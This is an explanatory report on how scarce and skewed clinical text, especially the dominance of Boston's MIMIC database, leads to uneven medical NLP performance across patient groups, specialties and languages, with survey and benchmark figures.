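# Underrepresented patients and specialties in medical natural language processing

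## How a shortage of clinical text leads to unequal performance

Medical natural language processing (medical NLP) is software that reads or writes clinical text, including clinical notes (what clinicians write in a patient's record), test reports, recorded consultations and the questions patients type into a chatbot. Early systems matched the words in a note against medical dictionaries and hand-written rules. Large language models (LLMs), which learn to interpret and produce language from very large amounts of text, now do much of this work.

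Developers train or test medical language processing systems on a corpus, a collection of texts. Clinical corpora are scarce, and those that exist come from few hospitals, languages and specialties. As a result, a group of patients can be underrepresented, meaning that it makes up a smaller share of the data than of the population a system will serve. This could produce a performance gap, in which the system is accurate on average but makes many more errors for some patients than for others.

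### What the software does

One long-standing use of medical natural language processing is finding facts in clinical notes. A hospital may want a list of every patient who reacted badly to a drug, but the reaction is often recorded only in a note, so a program extracts it from the notes. Other programs assign billing codes, summarize long charts, match patients to clinical trials or draft letters to insurers. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* (2026) lists all of these among the current uses of LLMs.

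Physicians used AI most often for summaries and paperwork in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*. Of the 1,342 US physicians who answered the question about how they use AI, 39% had it summarise research and standards of care, 30% had it write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% had it summarise charts. Fewer used it to draft replies to patients (19%), to translate (18%) or to help with a diagnosis (17%).

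Tools that draft clinical notes from the audio of a consultation have spread quickly. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports that 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals using Epic, the country's largest record system, had adopted one by June 2025. After adjustment for other hospital characteristics, the rate was 64.7% in metropolitan areas and 54.3% elsewhere. Patients also use language models directly. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare each day.

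### Where data enters a system

Data shapes an LLM at three points. During general pretraining, the model learns language from a very large, mostly non-medical collection of text. Developers may then fine-tune it on a smaller medical corpus. Finally, they test it, usually on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or records with known answers.

*Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models* (2026) points out that pretraining text contains few patient records because privacy rules keep them off the internet, and that the web pages used instead introduce biases and outdated or wrong medical claims. One exception is the training text for *A study of generative large language model for medical research and healthcare* (2023), which combined 82 billion words of real clinical notes with 195 billion words of general English. The notes covered about 2 million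 patients and more than 126 departments, but they all came from one Florida health system, so they left out people who get their care elsewhere.

Fine-tuning often uses no hospital notes. In *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the KMed team at NAVER, a South Korean internet company, describes a typical method. The team trained an open-weight general model on about 25,000 examination questions, 13,000 cases from published reports and tens of thousands of simulated consultations, in which a model wrote both sides. The developers of such a corpus largely decide who appears in it. The KMed team based the invented patients on the objectives of the Korean medical licensing examination, the mix of specialties among the invented doctors on US workforce statistics, and the habits of the invented lay users on 10,965 real chatbot conversations.

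The recipe works by the usual measures. On HealthBench Hard, which tests health conversations, the model's score rose from 23.80 to 51.48 when it reasoned before answering. But the six benchmarks in the main comparison consist of multiple-choice medical questions and health conversations, so a high score is weak evidence of how well the model would perform on a ward's own notes.

### Why real notes are scarce

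The first cause of the shortage is privacy law. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital must remove 18 categories of information from records before researchers can use them, including names, phone numbers, most dates and any location smaller than a state (*Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, 2008). The European Union's data protection regulation, GDPR, is stricter in effect. Tannier, Abbara and colleagues (2026) explain in *PARHAF, a human-authored corpus of clinical reports for fictitious patients in French* that a note without its direct identifiers counts only as pseudonymised, because nobody can guarantee that re-identification is impossible. French hospitals therefore cannot distribute such notes freely. Sharing a model trained on the notes instead of the text does not remove the privacy risk, because the model can memorise details about patients.

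*Clinical document corpora* (2025) counts 32 distinct corpora of German clinical text, but outsiders can access only five. One of these, a set of 200 discharge summaries, was released with its 11,000 sentences shuffled as an extra protection, which destroyed the structure of every document.

Researchers can ask patients for permission to use their records, but a corpus lawfully built on consent can still be unrepresentative. In *A Short Review of Ethical Challenges in Clinical Natural Language Processing*, Šuster, Tulkens and Daelemans (2017) note that obtaining consent takes time and money, that some patients have died, and that the people who agree are a skewed sample of those asked.

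Removing patients' identities from clinical text also takes work. The software in *Web-Based Application Based on Human-in-the-Loop Deep Learning for Deidentifying Free-Text Data* (2023) processed 280,785 notes in about 95 hours, but in testing it missed roughly one identifier in twenty. In *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* (2024), part of a name remained in 13 of the 71 reports that contained one, although reviewers thought only three of those 13 leaks could help anyone identify a person. Someone therefore has to check the output, and *Privacy-Aware, Public-Aligned* (2025) reports that even expert annotators often disagree about what counts as a risk. Removing too much can also delete clinical facts, a loss that *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) set out to measure. The strongest LLMs remove identities well, but hospital rules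 commonly forbid sending identifiable notes to a cloud service. In *SHIELD*, Posada (2026) therefore used large models' output to train small ones that a hospital can run behind its own firewall.

De-identified notes still lack the labels needed for training and testing, such as which sentence states the diagnosis. Clinicians have to add these by hand, and their time is expensive. To create PARHAF without real records, Tannier and colleagues paid 104 medical residents to write 7,394 reports about invented patients, budgeting an hour and at most €40 for each report. At €40 each, the writing alone would cost just under €300,000. Šuster and colleagues add that hospitals that pay for labels on real notes usually cannot share the labelled notes, so other hospitals have to repeat the work.

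Most research therefore uses small datasets from single institutions, as *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care* (2026) found in oncology, or the few public collections, mainly MIMIC, which comes from one Boston hospital. The shortage is uneven because the available notes come from patients at institutions that had the resources to release them.

### Why a small group carries little weight

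Training adjusts a model to lower its average loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are across all the training examples. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, write that average as a sum over groups:

$$R = \sum_k \alpha_k R_k$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the share of the data that comes from group $k$, and $R_k$ is the average loss within that group. Take the error rate as the loss, and suppose that one group supplies 95% of the records with an error rate of 10%, while another supplies 5% with an error rate of 30%. The overall error is

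$$0.95 \times 10\% + 0.05 \times 30\% = 9.5\% + 1.5\% = 11\%.$$

Halving the small group's error rate to 15% lowers the overall rate by only three quarters of a point, from 11% to 10.25%. A developer could get the same overall improvement by reducing the large group's error rate from 10% to about 9.2%, which is usually easier because there are 19 times as many examples to learn from.

If one model can fit both groups well, lowering the total error lowers the error for each, so the arithmetic alone does not create a gap. The small group does worse in two common situations: when reducing one group's error increases the other's, and when a developer with limited time and money spends them where they reduce the total error most.

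A group's share of the training data can also change over time. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a service that was nearly equally accurate for two user groups of equal size. Users quit in proportion to the errors they met, and the developer retrained on those who remained. Chance differences between the groups compounded, and after 500 rounds one group had almost vanished from the data. The simulation fits a patient-facing chatbot better than hospital software, because patients do not choose the program that reads their notes.

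Corpus builders can counteract this imbalance by giving rarer conditions a larger share of the reports. For PARHAF, Tannier and colleagues sampled conditions in proportion to the square root of their frequency in French hospitals and capped the most common ones. Below the cap, a condition 100 times as frequent as another gets only 10 times as many reports. Some fields were still missing because the specialties of the residents who wrote the reports limited what they could cover.

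### Four causes of a gap

A group's error rate cannot be inferred from its share of the data alone. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) trained a simple model on the intensive care notes of 25,879 adults to predict which patients would die in hospital, using word frequencies in notes from the first 48 hours. White patients made up 70.8% of the sample, but Hispanic patients, at 3.4%, had the lowest error rate. Death rates did not explain the pattern either, since 10.3% of Hispanic patients and 10.9% of Black patients died, yet the model's error rates for the two groups were far apart. An LLM might well distribute its errors differently.

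Missing text in the training corpus is still the most familiar cause of unequal performance. In *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical benchmark, the open model DeepSeek-V3 scored 82.67% on one set of questions in English and 54.67% in Zulu. The most likely explanation is that little Zulu text exists for a model to learn from, though the scores alone cannot prove that the training corpus lacked it.

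A group can also be well represented in a dataset but have less informative records. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) compared what 134,513 Americans reported about their own health with the diagnoses coded in their records. People who had delayed care or struggled to afford it had more diagnoses missing for 29 of 37 conditions. A model that predicted new diabetes from the records had a recall (the share of true cases it finds) of 66.4% for patients with standard access, 58.2% for those with cost problems and 57.0% for those who had delayed care. The study used coded entries rather than free text, but a visit that never happens produces no note either. Patients with cost problems or delayed care made up more than half of the participants, and more records of the same kind would not have helped them.

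Misrepresentation occurs when a group is in the data but is described inaccurately or in a stereotyped way. Šuster and colleagues cite a finding from weight clinics that clinicians were less likely to recognise obesity in young men, possibly because they saw these men as stocky. A program that learns from these clinicians' notes will learn the same omission, and a larger set of their notes will repeat it.

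Some cases are harder than others for any reader. If a patient's fatal complication sets in on day five, a note from day two may contain no sign of it, in which case a physician and a model would both miss it. A group with more such patients will have a higher error rate even if the developer has done everything right.

Chen and colleagues offer a partial way to tell these apart. They split each group's error into variance, bias and noise. Variance is the error that comes from the accident of which records landed in the training set. Bias, in this technical sense, comes from a model too rigid to fit the group, and noise is what the best possible model would still get wrong given the same information. As the number of training records $n$ grows, a group's error tends to follow the curve

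$$\text{error} \approx a\,n^{-b} + d$$

with $a$, $b$ and $d$ fitted separately for each group. The first term fades as a developer adds records, and $d$ stays. A gap that closes with more data points to absence. In the intensive care notes, some of the gaps between ethnic groups did narrow in this way.

Thin records and hard cases both contribute to $d$, so the curve cannot separate them, but adding new information can. When Zink and colleagues added patients' self-reported conditions to their diabetes model, recall for the group with cost problems rose from 58.2% to 69.4%. The model had missed those cases because the record lacked information it needed, not because they were hard to predict. The curve cannot detect misrepresentation, because the calculation treats the recorded answer as true. If the chart omits a young man's obesity, a model that also omits it counts as correct.

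Each of these diagnoses requires a measured error rate for the group, which is often missing. If the testers in the worked example had drawn records only from the large group, they would have reported an error rate of 10% and missed the small group's 30%. Including a few patients from the small group barely helps. A test of 200 records would include about ten of them and perhaps three errors, too few for a useful confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data). The testers also need to know which group each patient belongs to, and privacy rules can remove that information. Notes that are safe to share under HIPAA's list give no location below the state and put everyone aged 90 or over in a single category, so a researcher working from those notes alone cannot compare a rural county with the city next to it, or patients of 91 with patients of 98.

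## Public clinical notes and the Boston hospital that dominates them

Researchers who can't get real clinical notes from their own hospital usually use records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The hospital and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) remove patients' identities from these records and release them as a database called MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care). Other teams have trained and tested models on MIMIC, and labelled and translated its sentences. Many of the resulting datasets and models therefore have the same gaps as MIMIC.

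### Two versions of one hospital's records

MIMIC-III, the older of the two widely used versions, covers intensive care from 2001 to 2012. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016), in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, count 38,597 adults (aged 16 or over) and 7,870 newborns. The database contains about 2.1 million notes. Khambete, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Quantification of BERT Diagnosis Generalizability Across Medical Specialties Using Semantic Dataset Distance*, drew a random sample of 5,020 of them. About half were nursing notes and a quarter were radiology reports. Physicians' notes made up 7% and discharge summaries 3%, and the rest included heart-test reports and a few notes by dietitians, pharmacists and social workers.

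*MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a newer version that moves the period forward to 2008–2019 and adds patients who came to the emergency department. Its free text is released separately as *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), which contains 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports but no other types of note. The newer version has many more patients than the earlier one but far fewer types of note.

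| | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2001–2012 | 2008–2019 |
| Patients | Intensive care | Emergency department and intensive care |
| Ages | Newborns, and 16 or over | 18 or over at first visit |
| Notes | About 2.1 million, of many types | About 2.7 million, all discharge summaries or radiology reports |

The database has grown since. *M3*, which describes a tool for querying MIMIC in ordinary language, reports that the current release, version 3.1, covers about 364,627 people and 546,028 hospital stays. The official MIMIC documentation still lists only those two types of note.

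Software removed identifying details from the notes in MIMIC-III by comparing the text with large dictionaries and searching for typical patterns. The MIT team also shifted each patient's dates by a random amount, so every stay appears to happen between 2100 and 2200, while the intervals within a patient's record remain correct. Patients over 89 appear to be more than 300 years old, which hides their true age.

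The MIMIC-IV team deleted anything that either hand-written rules or a neural network flagged as an identifier. This approach had found 99.9% of identifiers in an earlier test on radiology reports, and a manual check of discharge summaries found none left. An overall figure like 99.9% can hide worse results for some kinds of name. *Annotated MIMIC-IV discharge summaries for a study on deidentification of names* (2023) provides names and note templates for testing whether it does.

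The team went further with the discharge summaries, removing the Social History and Discharge Instructions sections. Johnson and colleagues say these sections carried a higher risk of re-identification and were irrelevant to medical care. The second reason is hard to accept, because doctors typically record smoking, drinking, work and housing in the social history. Researchers testing whether software recognises homelessness have therefore lost the most useful part of the note.

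Anyone can apply to use MIMIC. Applicants take a course on research with human participants and sign an agreement not to share the data or try to identify patients. For MIMIC-III, approval took at least a week. The hospital's ethics board waived individual consent, so MIMIC avoids the skew that arises when only some patients consent.

### Who the patients are

Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues (2021), in *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories*, counted 46,520 patients in MIMIC-III, of whom 44% were female. White patients made up 70% of the total, Black patients 8%, Hispanic patients 4%, Asian patients 4% and other groups 3%, which leaves about 11% with no recorded ethnicity.

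Whether these shares are low depends on the population a system will serve. The 2010 US census, taken near the end of the collection period, allows three comparisons:

| Group | MIMIC-III | Massachusetts | Boston | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8% | 7% | 24% | 13% |
| Hispanic | 4% | 10% | 17% | 16% |
| Asian | 4% | 5% | 9% | 5% |

Black patients are slightly overrepresented compared with the state's population and heavily underrepresented compared with the city's. Hispanic patients are underrepresented on every comparison, and their share is only about a quarter of their share of the national population, which is the relevant benchmark for software sold across the country. These comparisons are rough because the census counts Hispanic origin separately from race, and the missing 11% could raise any of the shares. Intensive care patients also tend to be old (the median adult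 in MIMIC-III was 65.8 years old), and older Americans are more often White than younger ones.

In MIMIC-IV, women account for 52.2% of hospital stays but only 44.2% of intensive care stays. Their low share in intensive care records therefore comes from who is admitted to intensive care, not from how MIT selected records. These figures cannot show whether fewer women needed intensive care or whether doctors were less likely to send them there.

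MIMIC-III has no patients between the newborn period and age 16, and MIMIC-IV excludes everyone who was under 18 at their first visit, including newborns. MIMIC-IV also excludes people on a hospital list of those who need extra privacy protection. Neither version includes visit notes from family doctors or outpatient clinics. Sogancioglu and colleagues found that only 1% of MIMIC-III admissions had a pregnancy-related code.

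The notes describe the illnesses of a large hospital's sickest patients. Diseases of the heart and circulation were the main diagnosis in 36.6% of adult stays in MIMIC-III, and 11.5% of adult admissions ended in death. Testing a program only on these notes shows little about how well it would handle the sore throats, repeat prescriptions and mild depression that family doctors deal with every day.

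MIMIC is useful for research on underrepresentation because it records patients' ethnicity and insurance, and MIMIC-III also records their language. Researchers can therefore calculate separate error rates for different groups. Many collections of notes lack this information.

### Why so few other notes are available

MIMIC dominates more because other datasets are hard to obtain than because of what it contains. In *Clinical Text Datasets for Medical Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched 3,962 papers and 239 research-competition tasks and found 192 clinical text datasets that their creators said were public. When the team requested them, it obtained 91, and another 14 were available under regulated access. The remaining 87, or 45%, were unavailable.

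The available datasets came from 14 countries and covered nine languages, but none came from Africa or Oceania. Intensive care was the most common clinical focus, with 18 datasets, followed by respiratory disease with 13 and cardiovascular disease with 11. MIMIC probably explains much of that ranking. The datasets in the review contain more than 10 million records. The two MIMIC versions contain about 4.7 million notes, with some overlap because both cover 2008 to 2012.

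Hospitals have been more willing to share numbers than text. Johnson and colleagues list several other public intensive care databases, including one from 208 US hospitals and one with 12,881 patients from a Chinese children's hospital. They add that most public datasets contain only clinical measurements, not free text. Researchers can therefore study the heart rates of children in intensive care more easily than their clinical notes.

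Clinical text often exists but is unavailable to outside researchers, as in Germany. Udo Hahn's 2025 review *Clinical document corpora* describes one German collection of about 25 million documents and another of 5 million, neither of which outsiders can use. Of the five corpora that outsiders might be able to access, only two are ready for release under a standard agreement like MIMIC's. One consists of the shuffled discharge summaries, and the other, CARDIO:DE, has 500 cardiology letters with their structure intact. Access to a third, which has 300 letters from eye departments, has to be negotiated privately.

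Hahn attributes much of this to legal uncertainty. European law has no equivalent of HIPAA's list of identifiers, and German law permits release when re-identification would take "unreasonable efforts" but doesn't define the term. Hospital administrators face the legal risk if they guess wrong, so they usually refuse to release notes.

GeMTeX, a larger German corpus now under construction, will have more than 150,000 documents from six hospitals, and its organisers ask every patient for consent. It covers cardiology, pathology, pharmacy and neurology, so it should widen the range of public notes well beyond intensive care. Outsiders will still need an agreement to use it.

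The European Health Data Space is an EU regulation that came into force in March 2025. Under the regulation as adopted, most of its rules on research use apply from 2029. Hospitals will then have to make records available to researchers who hold a permit from a national access body. The researchers will work inside a secure computing environment and may take out only results that contain no personal data. Patients can opt out.

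These rules could give researchers access to notes from hospitals that have never released any, which would help them measure errors among patients whom MIMIC leaves out. The rules are unlikely to produce a European equivalent of MIMIC, because nobody will be able to download the notes, label them and share the result with other teams.

### How the same notes reappear elsewhere

Some datasets and models draw on MIMIC but do not carry its name. One is MedNLI, a test of medical reasoning introduced in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (Romanov and Shivade, 2018). Romanov and Shivade took 4,683 sentences from the Past Medical History sections of MIMIC-III notes. Four clinicians wrote three new sentences for each: one that was definitely true of the patient, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Patient has type II diabetes", the three could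 be that the patient has a chronic condition, has hypertension, and has normal insulin levels without medication. A model reads each of the resulting 14,049 sentence pairs and decides which of the three relations holds.

The clinicians' habits made the test easier than it looks. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, trained a simple program on the clinicians' sentences without showing it the original sentence about the patient. The program scored 62.6, compared with 33.3 for guessing, because the false sentences often described good health, such as a normal heart rhythm or normal blood sugar.

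That shortcut depends on the source of the notes. Intensive care patients are very ill, so the quickest way to contradict a sentence about one of them is to write that something is normal. If the clinicians had started from notes on routine check-ups, many of the false sentences would have described illness instead, and a model that learned the shortcut from MedNLI would do badly on them.

Other teams have since translated MedNLI. Yang, Li and colleagues included it in GlobMed, a machine-translated dataset (*Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, 2026). For seven of its languages, *HealMed* reused GlobMed's translations after medical experts had corrected them. Both benchmarks contain MedNLI in Swahili and Zulu, but the patients in those items were in intensive care in Boston between 2001 and 2012. A good score on them shows that a model can read the language, but is weak evidence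 that it knows the illnesses and treatments common where the language is spoken.

Hahn found three corpora of clinical notes translated into German, all derived from MIMIC. They are easy to obtain because they fall under MIMIC's access rules, but Hahn warns that American doctors write differently from German ones. MIMIC is also the basis for MIMIC-RD, a test on rare diseases.

The notes have also spread through models trained on them. BERT, which Google released in 2018, represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the words on both sides of it. *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (2019) introduced ClinicalBERT, a version trained further on MIMIC-III notes. *Hurtful Words* (2020), an audit of bias in this type of model, mentions several BERT models trained on MIMIC notes and adds another.

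Researchers then tested some of these models on the same notes used to train them. *Prediction of ICD Codes with Clinical BERT Embeddings and Text Augmentation* (2020) used ClinicalBERT to predict the billing codes of MIMIC-III patients. ClinicalBERT's training data probably included the test notes, though not the codes. A good result in such a test is weak evidence that the model would work at another hospital.

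Even testing a model on a different public collection may not solve this problem. Spasic and Nenadic (2020), in *Clinical Text Data in Machine Learning*, reviewed 110 studies of English clinical notes. Many used collections released for research competitions, but Beth Israel Deaconess had contributed to several of those. It was one of three sources for a 2010 collection, one of two for a 2012 collection and the only source for a 2013 collection. A team that trained a model on MIMIC and tested it on the 2013 collection would have used notes from the same hospital for both.

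### A 2020 test across specialties

If one hospital's notes can stand in for all others, a model trained on one kind of note should work on another. Khambete and colleagues tested part of this assumption on notes from MIMIC-III. They collected 2,955 sentences that named a cancer, heart or lung condition, and two physicians labelled whether the patient had the condition, did not have it or might have it. They then trained SciBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on scientific papers, on sentences from one, two or all three specialties, and tested each resulting model on every combination of specialties.

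Models trained on a single specialty had an average area under the curve (AUC) of 0.92 on that specialty, 0.87 on mixtures that included it and 0.83 on sentences from other specialties only. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen sentence that should have a given label above one that should not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The averages suggest a steady decline, but the individual results do not. Averaged over the three labels, they were:

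| Training sentences | Cancer test | Heart test | Lung test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer only | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Heart only | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Lung only | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| All three | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

On the heart and lung tests, training on a different specialty lowered scores by at most 0.04 points, and the cancer model slightly outperformed the heart model on heart sentences. Nearly all of the decline came from the heart and lung models' scores on cancer sentences.

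The heart and lung models may have performed poorly on cancer notes because of the longer, denser sentences in discharge summaries rather than because of the specialty. Discharge summaries supplied 68% of the cancer sentences and the entire cancer test set, but only 3% to 4% of the heart and lung sentences. The heart and lung models were trained mostly on nursing notes and radiology reports. Khambete and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance and also found that notes of the same type resembled one another more than notes from the same specialty did.

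The mixed training set gave the more useful result. It was about the same size as the single-specialty sets, yet the model trained on it matched or beat the specialist model on all three tests, so mixing specialties did not reduce accuracy, at least on this small task.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because SciBERT is tiny by current standards and a recent LLM would probably handle these sentences well in any specialty. Note type could still matter for smaller models trained on MIMIC-IV, whose only notes are discharge summaries and radiology reports. A hospital that used such a model on nursing notes would be applying it to a type of text missing from its training data.

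### Training data or test data

One could argue that MIMIC's gaps matter less than they did in 2020, because general LLMs learn mostly from other text and MIMIC's users are not allowed to post the notes online, where developers could collect them. On this view, a shortage of Asian or Hispanic patients in one Boston database can hardly explain how a large general model treats these patients.

That is probably right for the largest models, but it is less convincing for small models that hospitals run on their own computers, where a modest set of clinical notes can make up much of the medical training. MIMIC also still enters training through datasets derived from it, such as MedNLI. Yang and colleagues trained a set of small multilingual models on GlobMed, which includes MedNLI.

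Models are also tested on MIMIC, and *Large Language Model Benchmarks in Medical Tasks* (2024) names MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV among the key benchmarks for medical language models. Leaving a group of patients out of the training data may not cause errors, since a model can learn about the group from other text. But if the group is missing from the test data, nobody sees the errors the model makes on it, whatever the model learned from.

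This problem is less serious when a group is scarce in the data than when it is absent. A random sample of 1,000 MIMIC-III patients would include only about 40 Asian patients, too few for a precise error rate. But the whole database has roughly 1,900, so a team could deliberately select 500 of them and get a much better estimate, provided it can pay clinicians to label the notes.

Sampling MIMIC differently will not yield notes about ten-year-olds, notes from visits to family doctors or notes in Zulu. Its released notes come from patients seen up to 2019, before hospitals widely adopted software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, so it also can't be used to test how models handle this newest kind of clinical text. Testing a model on any of these requires other datasets, and Wu and colleagues could not obtain almost half of the datasets that were supposed to be public.

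## Specialties and age groups that research rarely covers

When clinical notes are scarce in a specialty, researchers can still test a model on examination questions or on vignettes, which are short written patient cases, usually invented. Even so, most published studies cover a handful of fields, and general practice, where many people get most of their care, is among the least studied.

### Where the studies are

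*Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 519 studies that appeared between January 2022 and February 2024. About a quarter dealt with healthcare in general, while internal medicine accounted for 16.4%, surgery for 11.4% and ophthalmology for 6.9%. Only three studies (0.6%) covered nuclear medicine, two (0.4%) covered physical medicine (rehabilitation after illness or injury) and one (0.2%) covered medical genetics.

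Only 5% of the studies used data from real patient care. The largest group, 44.5%, tested medical knowledge, for example with questions from licensing examinations. This affects which specialties get attention, because a study that uses an exam takes on its mix of specialties, which may not match the mix seen in clinics.

Real patient data had become more common by September 2025. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, found 4,609 studies, of which 1,048 (23%) used real patient data, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,704 used exam-style tasks. The two reviews may have defined "real" data differently, so the rise from 5% to 23% is only approximate. At least a quarter of the studies had a sample of fewer than 30.

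Only 19 of the 4,609 studies were prospective randomised trials, which assign people by chance to get a treatment or tool or go without it, and then follow what happens. Medicine has more than 19 specialties, so some probably have no such trial.

The most detailed count by field comes from Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*. They searched for studies in January 2025, kept 247 and sorted them into 19 specialties, sometimes placing a study in more than one. Ten of the 19 show the spread:

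| Specialty | Studies | Share of 247 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal medicine | 57 | 23.1% |
| Surgery | 40 | 16.2% |
| Radiology | 35 | 14.2% |
| Ophthalmology | 24 | 9.7% |
| Emergency medicine | 16 | 6.5% |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 12 | 4.9% |
| Paediatrics | 11 | 4.5% |
| Psychiatry | 7 | 2.8% |
| Rehabilitation | 3 | 1.2% |
| General practice | 3 | 1.2% |

Ophthalmology had eight times as many studies as general practice, although far more people see a general practitioner in a given year than an eye specialist. Paediatrics also seems under-researched. Under-18s made up about 22% of the US population in the 2020 census, but their fair share of the research would be smaller because they need less medical care than older people.

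The smallest counts are uncertain because Matsuoka and colleagues had a language model assign the specialties and did not check its choices against human reviewers. A field listed with three studies could have two or five. Their list also has no category for geriatrics, neurology or genetics, so a study of frailty or dementia is counted under another category, most likely internal medicine or psychiatry.

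Fields with few studies can be left out of accuracy comparisons. The meta-analysis *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions* pools results from 41 studies and compares scores across subjects such as anatomy and pharmacology. It gives no separate comparison for subjects with fewer than five studies, which excludes behavioural science, bioethics, statistics and genetics.

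### How often researchers test for bias

Even a specialty with many studies can have few that compare groups of patients. Gupta, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Evaluation in Medical Applications of Large Language Models*, counted how many studies in three specialties explicitly tested for bias, most often by gender, race or age. These tests appeared in 21 of 180 psychiatry studies (11.7%), 5 of 51 oncology studies (9.8%) and 7 of 107 radiology studies (6.5%). The differences between specialties could be due to chance.

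The totals in the review's abstract are inconsistent. It lists "more than 1,800" records screened by title and abstract, but 3,664 later screened by full text, which should be the smaller number. Across all specialties, 278 of 1,035 eligible studies (27%) tested for bias. If that total includes the three specialties, about 35% of the studies in all other fields must have tested for bias, more than three times the rate in these three. That is possible, but the specialty figures may instead come from a different pool of studies. The safest conclusion is that most studies did not test for bias.

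*A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) collected 467 papers on fairness. Nine fields had fewer than five papers each: family medicine, rheumatology, rehabilitation, immunology, haematology, anaesthesiology, occupational health, oral health, and ear, nose and throat medicine. The review covers all clinical AI, and little of it concerns text. About half of the papers used tables of patient data and 31% used images. MIMIC was the only public text collection used in five or more papers, appearing in six on intensive care and mental health.

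Some specialties attract AI research but little research on fairness. Ear, nose and throat medicine had 18 language model studies in the count by Matsuoka and colleagues, more than emergency medicine, yet it is among the nine fields with hardly any fairness papers. In oral health, Liu and colleagues found only one study about fairness, although an earlier review they cite had found around 200 studies of AI in the field by 2020.

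Matsuoka and colleagues report a much higher figure, with 93 of their 247 studies (37.7%) addressing "fairness and inclusiveness". Much of the difference comes from their definition, which includes ratings of whether an answer was "concise" or "comprehensive", so a study could count without comparing any groups of patients. They also conclude from the category's low average score, 0.58 out of 1, that models struggle to produce equitable answers. The score can't support that conclusion, since it may partly reflect wordy answers.

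### Scores by specialty

Models do not necessarily do badly in rarely studied fields. Checking this requires a benchmark that covers many specialties in the same way, and several such benchmarks appeared in 2026.

The largest of these benchmarks, *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), contains 2,756 cases in 38 specialties. The cases come from four online medical communities, two in English and two in Chinese, where doctors answer questions from patients or colleagues. Software turned each doctor's reply into a checklist averaging about six points, weighted by importance, with negative weights for harmful or false statements. Another model then graded the tested models' answers against the checklist. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 38 models tested, with 39.2%.

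An answer loses marks for omitting anything important that the doctor mentioned, so that figure does not mean that 61% of its answers were wrong. The automatic marking is also imperfect. Its scores had a correlation of 0.54 with those of two physicians on 50 cases, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

The models consistently scored higher in gastroenterology and emergency medicine. They scored low in dentistry and oral surgery, paediatric surgery, and allergy and immunology. Some of these fields have few cases. Gastroenterology has 375, urology 210 and psychiatry 205, while the other 35 specialties average 56 each.

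A different ranking emerges from *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), a benchmark of clinical questions that standard guidelines do not settle. These are the percentages that three of its eight models answered correctly:

| Field | GPT-5.2 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 72.7 | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| Intensive care | 61.8 | 52.9 | 55.9 |
| Dentistry | 57.1 | 28.6 | 42.9 |
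| Paediatrics | 57.1 | 64.3 | 42.9 |
| Internal medicine | 56.7 | 54.2 | 50.4 |
| Neurology | 23.5 | 35.3 | 17.7 |

GPT-5.2 did as well in dentistry as in internal medicine, while the other two models did worse. In obstetrics and gynaecology, it scored twice as high as they did. But judging from the percentages, the test has only about 11 questions in that field, 14 in paediatrics and 17 in neurology. With eight right answers out of 11, the true accuracy could be from 43% to 90%.

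The most consistent result was in neurology, the weakest field for seven of the eight models. But all eight answered the same 17 or so questions, so the agreement could mean that those questions were hard.

*MEDSYN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about obstetrics and gynaecology. It tested 18 models on 452 complex published cases, most from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with scans, laboratory results and microscope images. On the 398 English cases, the leading commercial models, including GPT-5.2, did worse as a group in obstetrics, gynaecology and paediatrics than in other fields.

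The images may partly explain this. When experts' written descriptions replaced them, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the English cases rose from 60.5% to 75.1%. If diagnosis in some specialties relies more on scans, low scores there could come from poor image reading rather than weak medical knowledge, and a program that reads only notes would not have that problem.

### Children

Doctors calculate many of a child's drug doses from body weight, the normal ranges for test results change as children grow, and a parent often describes the symptoms. A model trained mostly on adult medicine could get any of these wrong.

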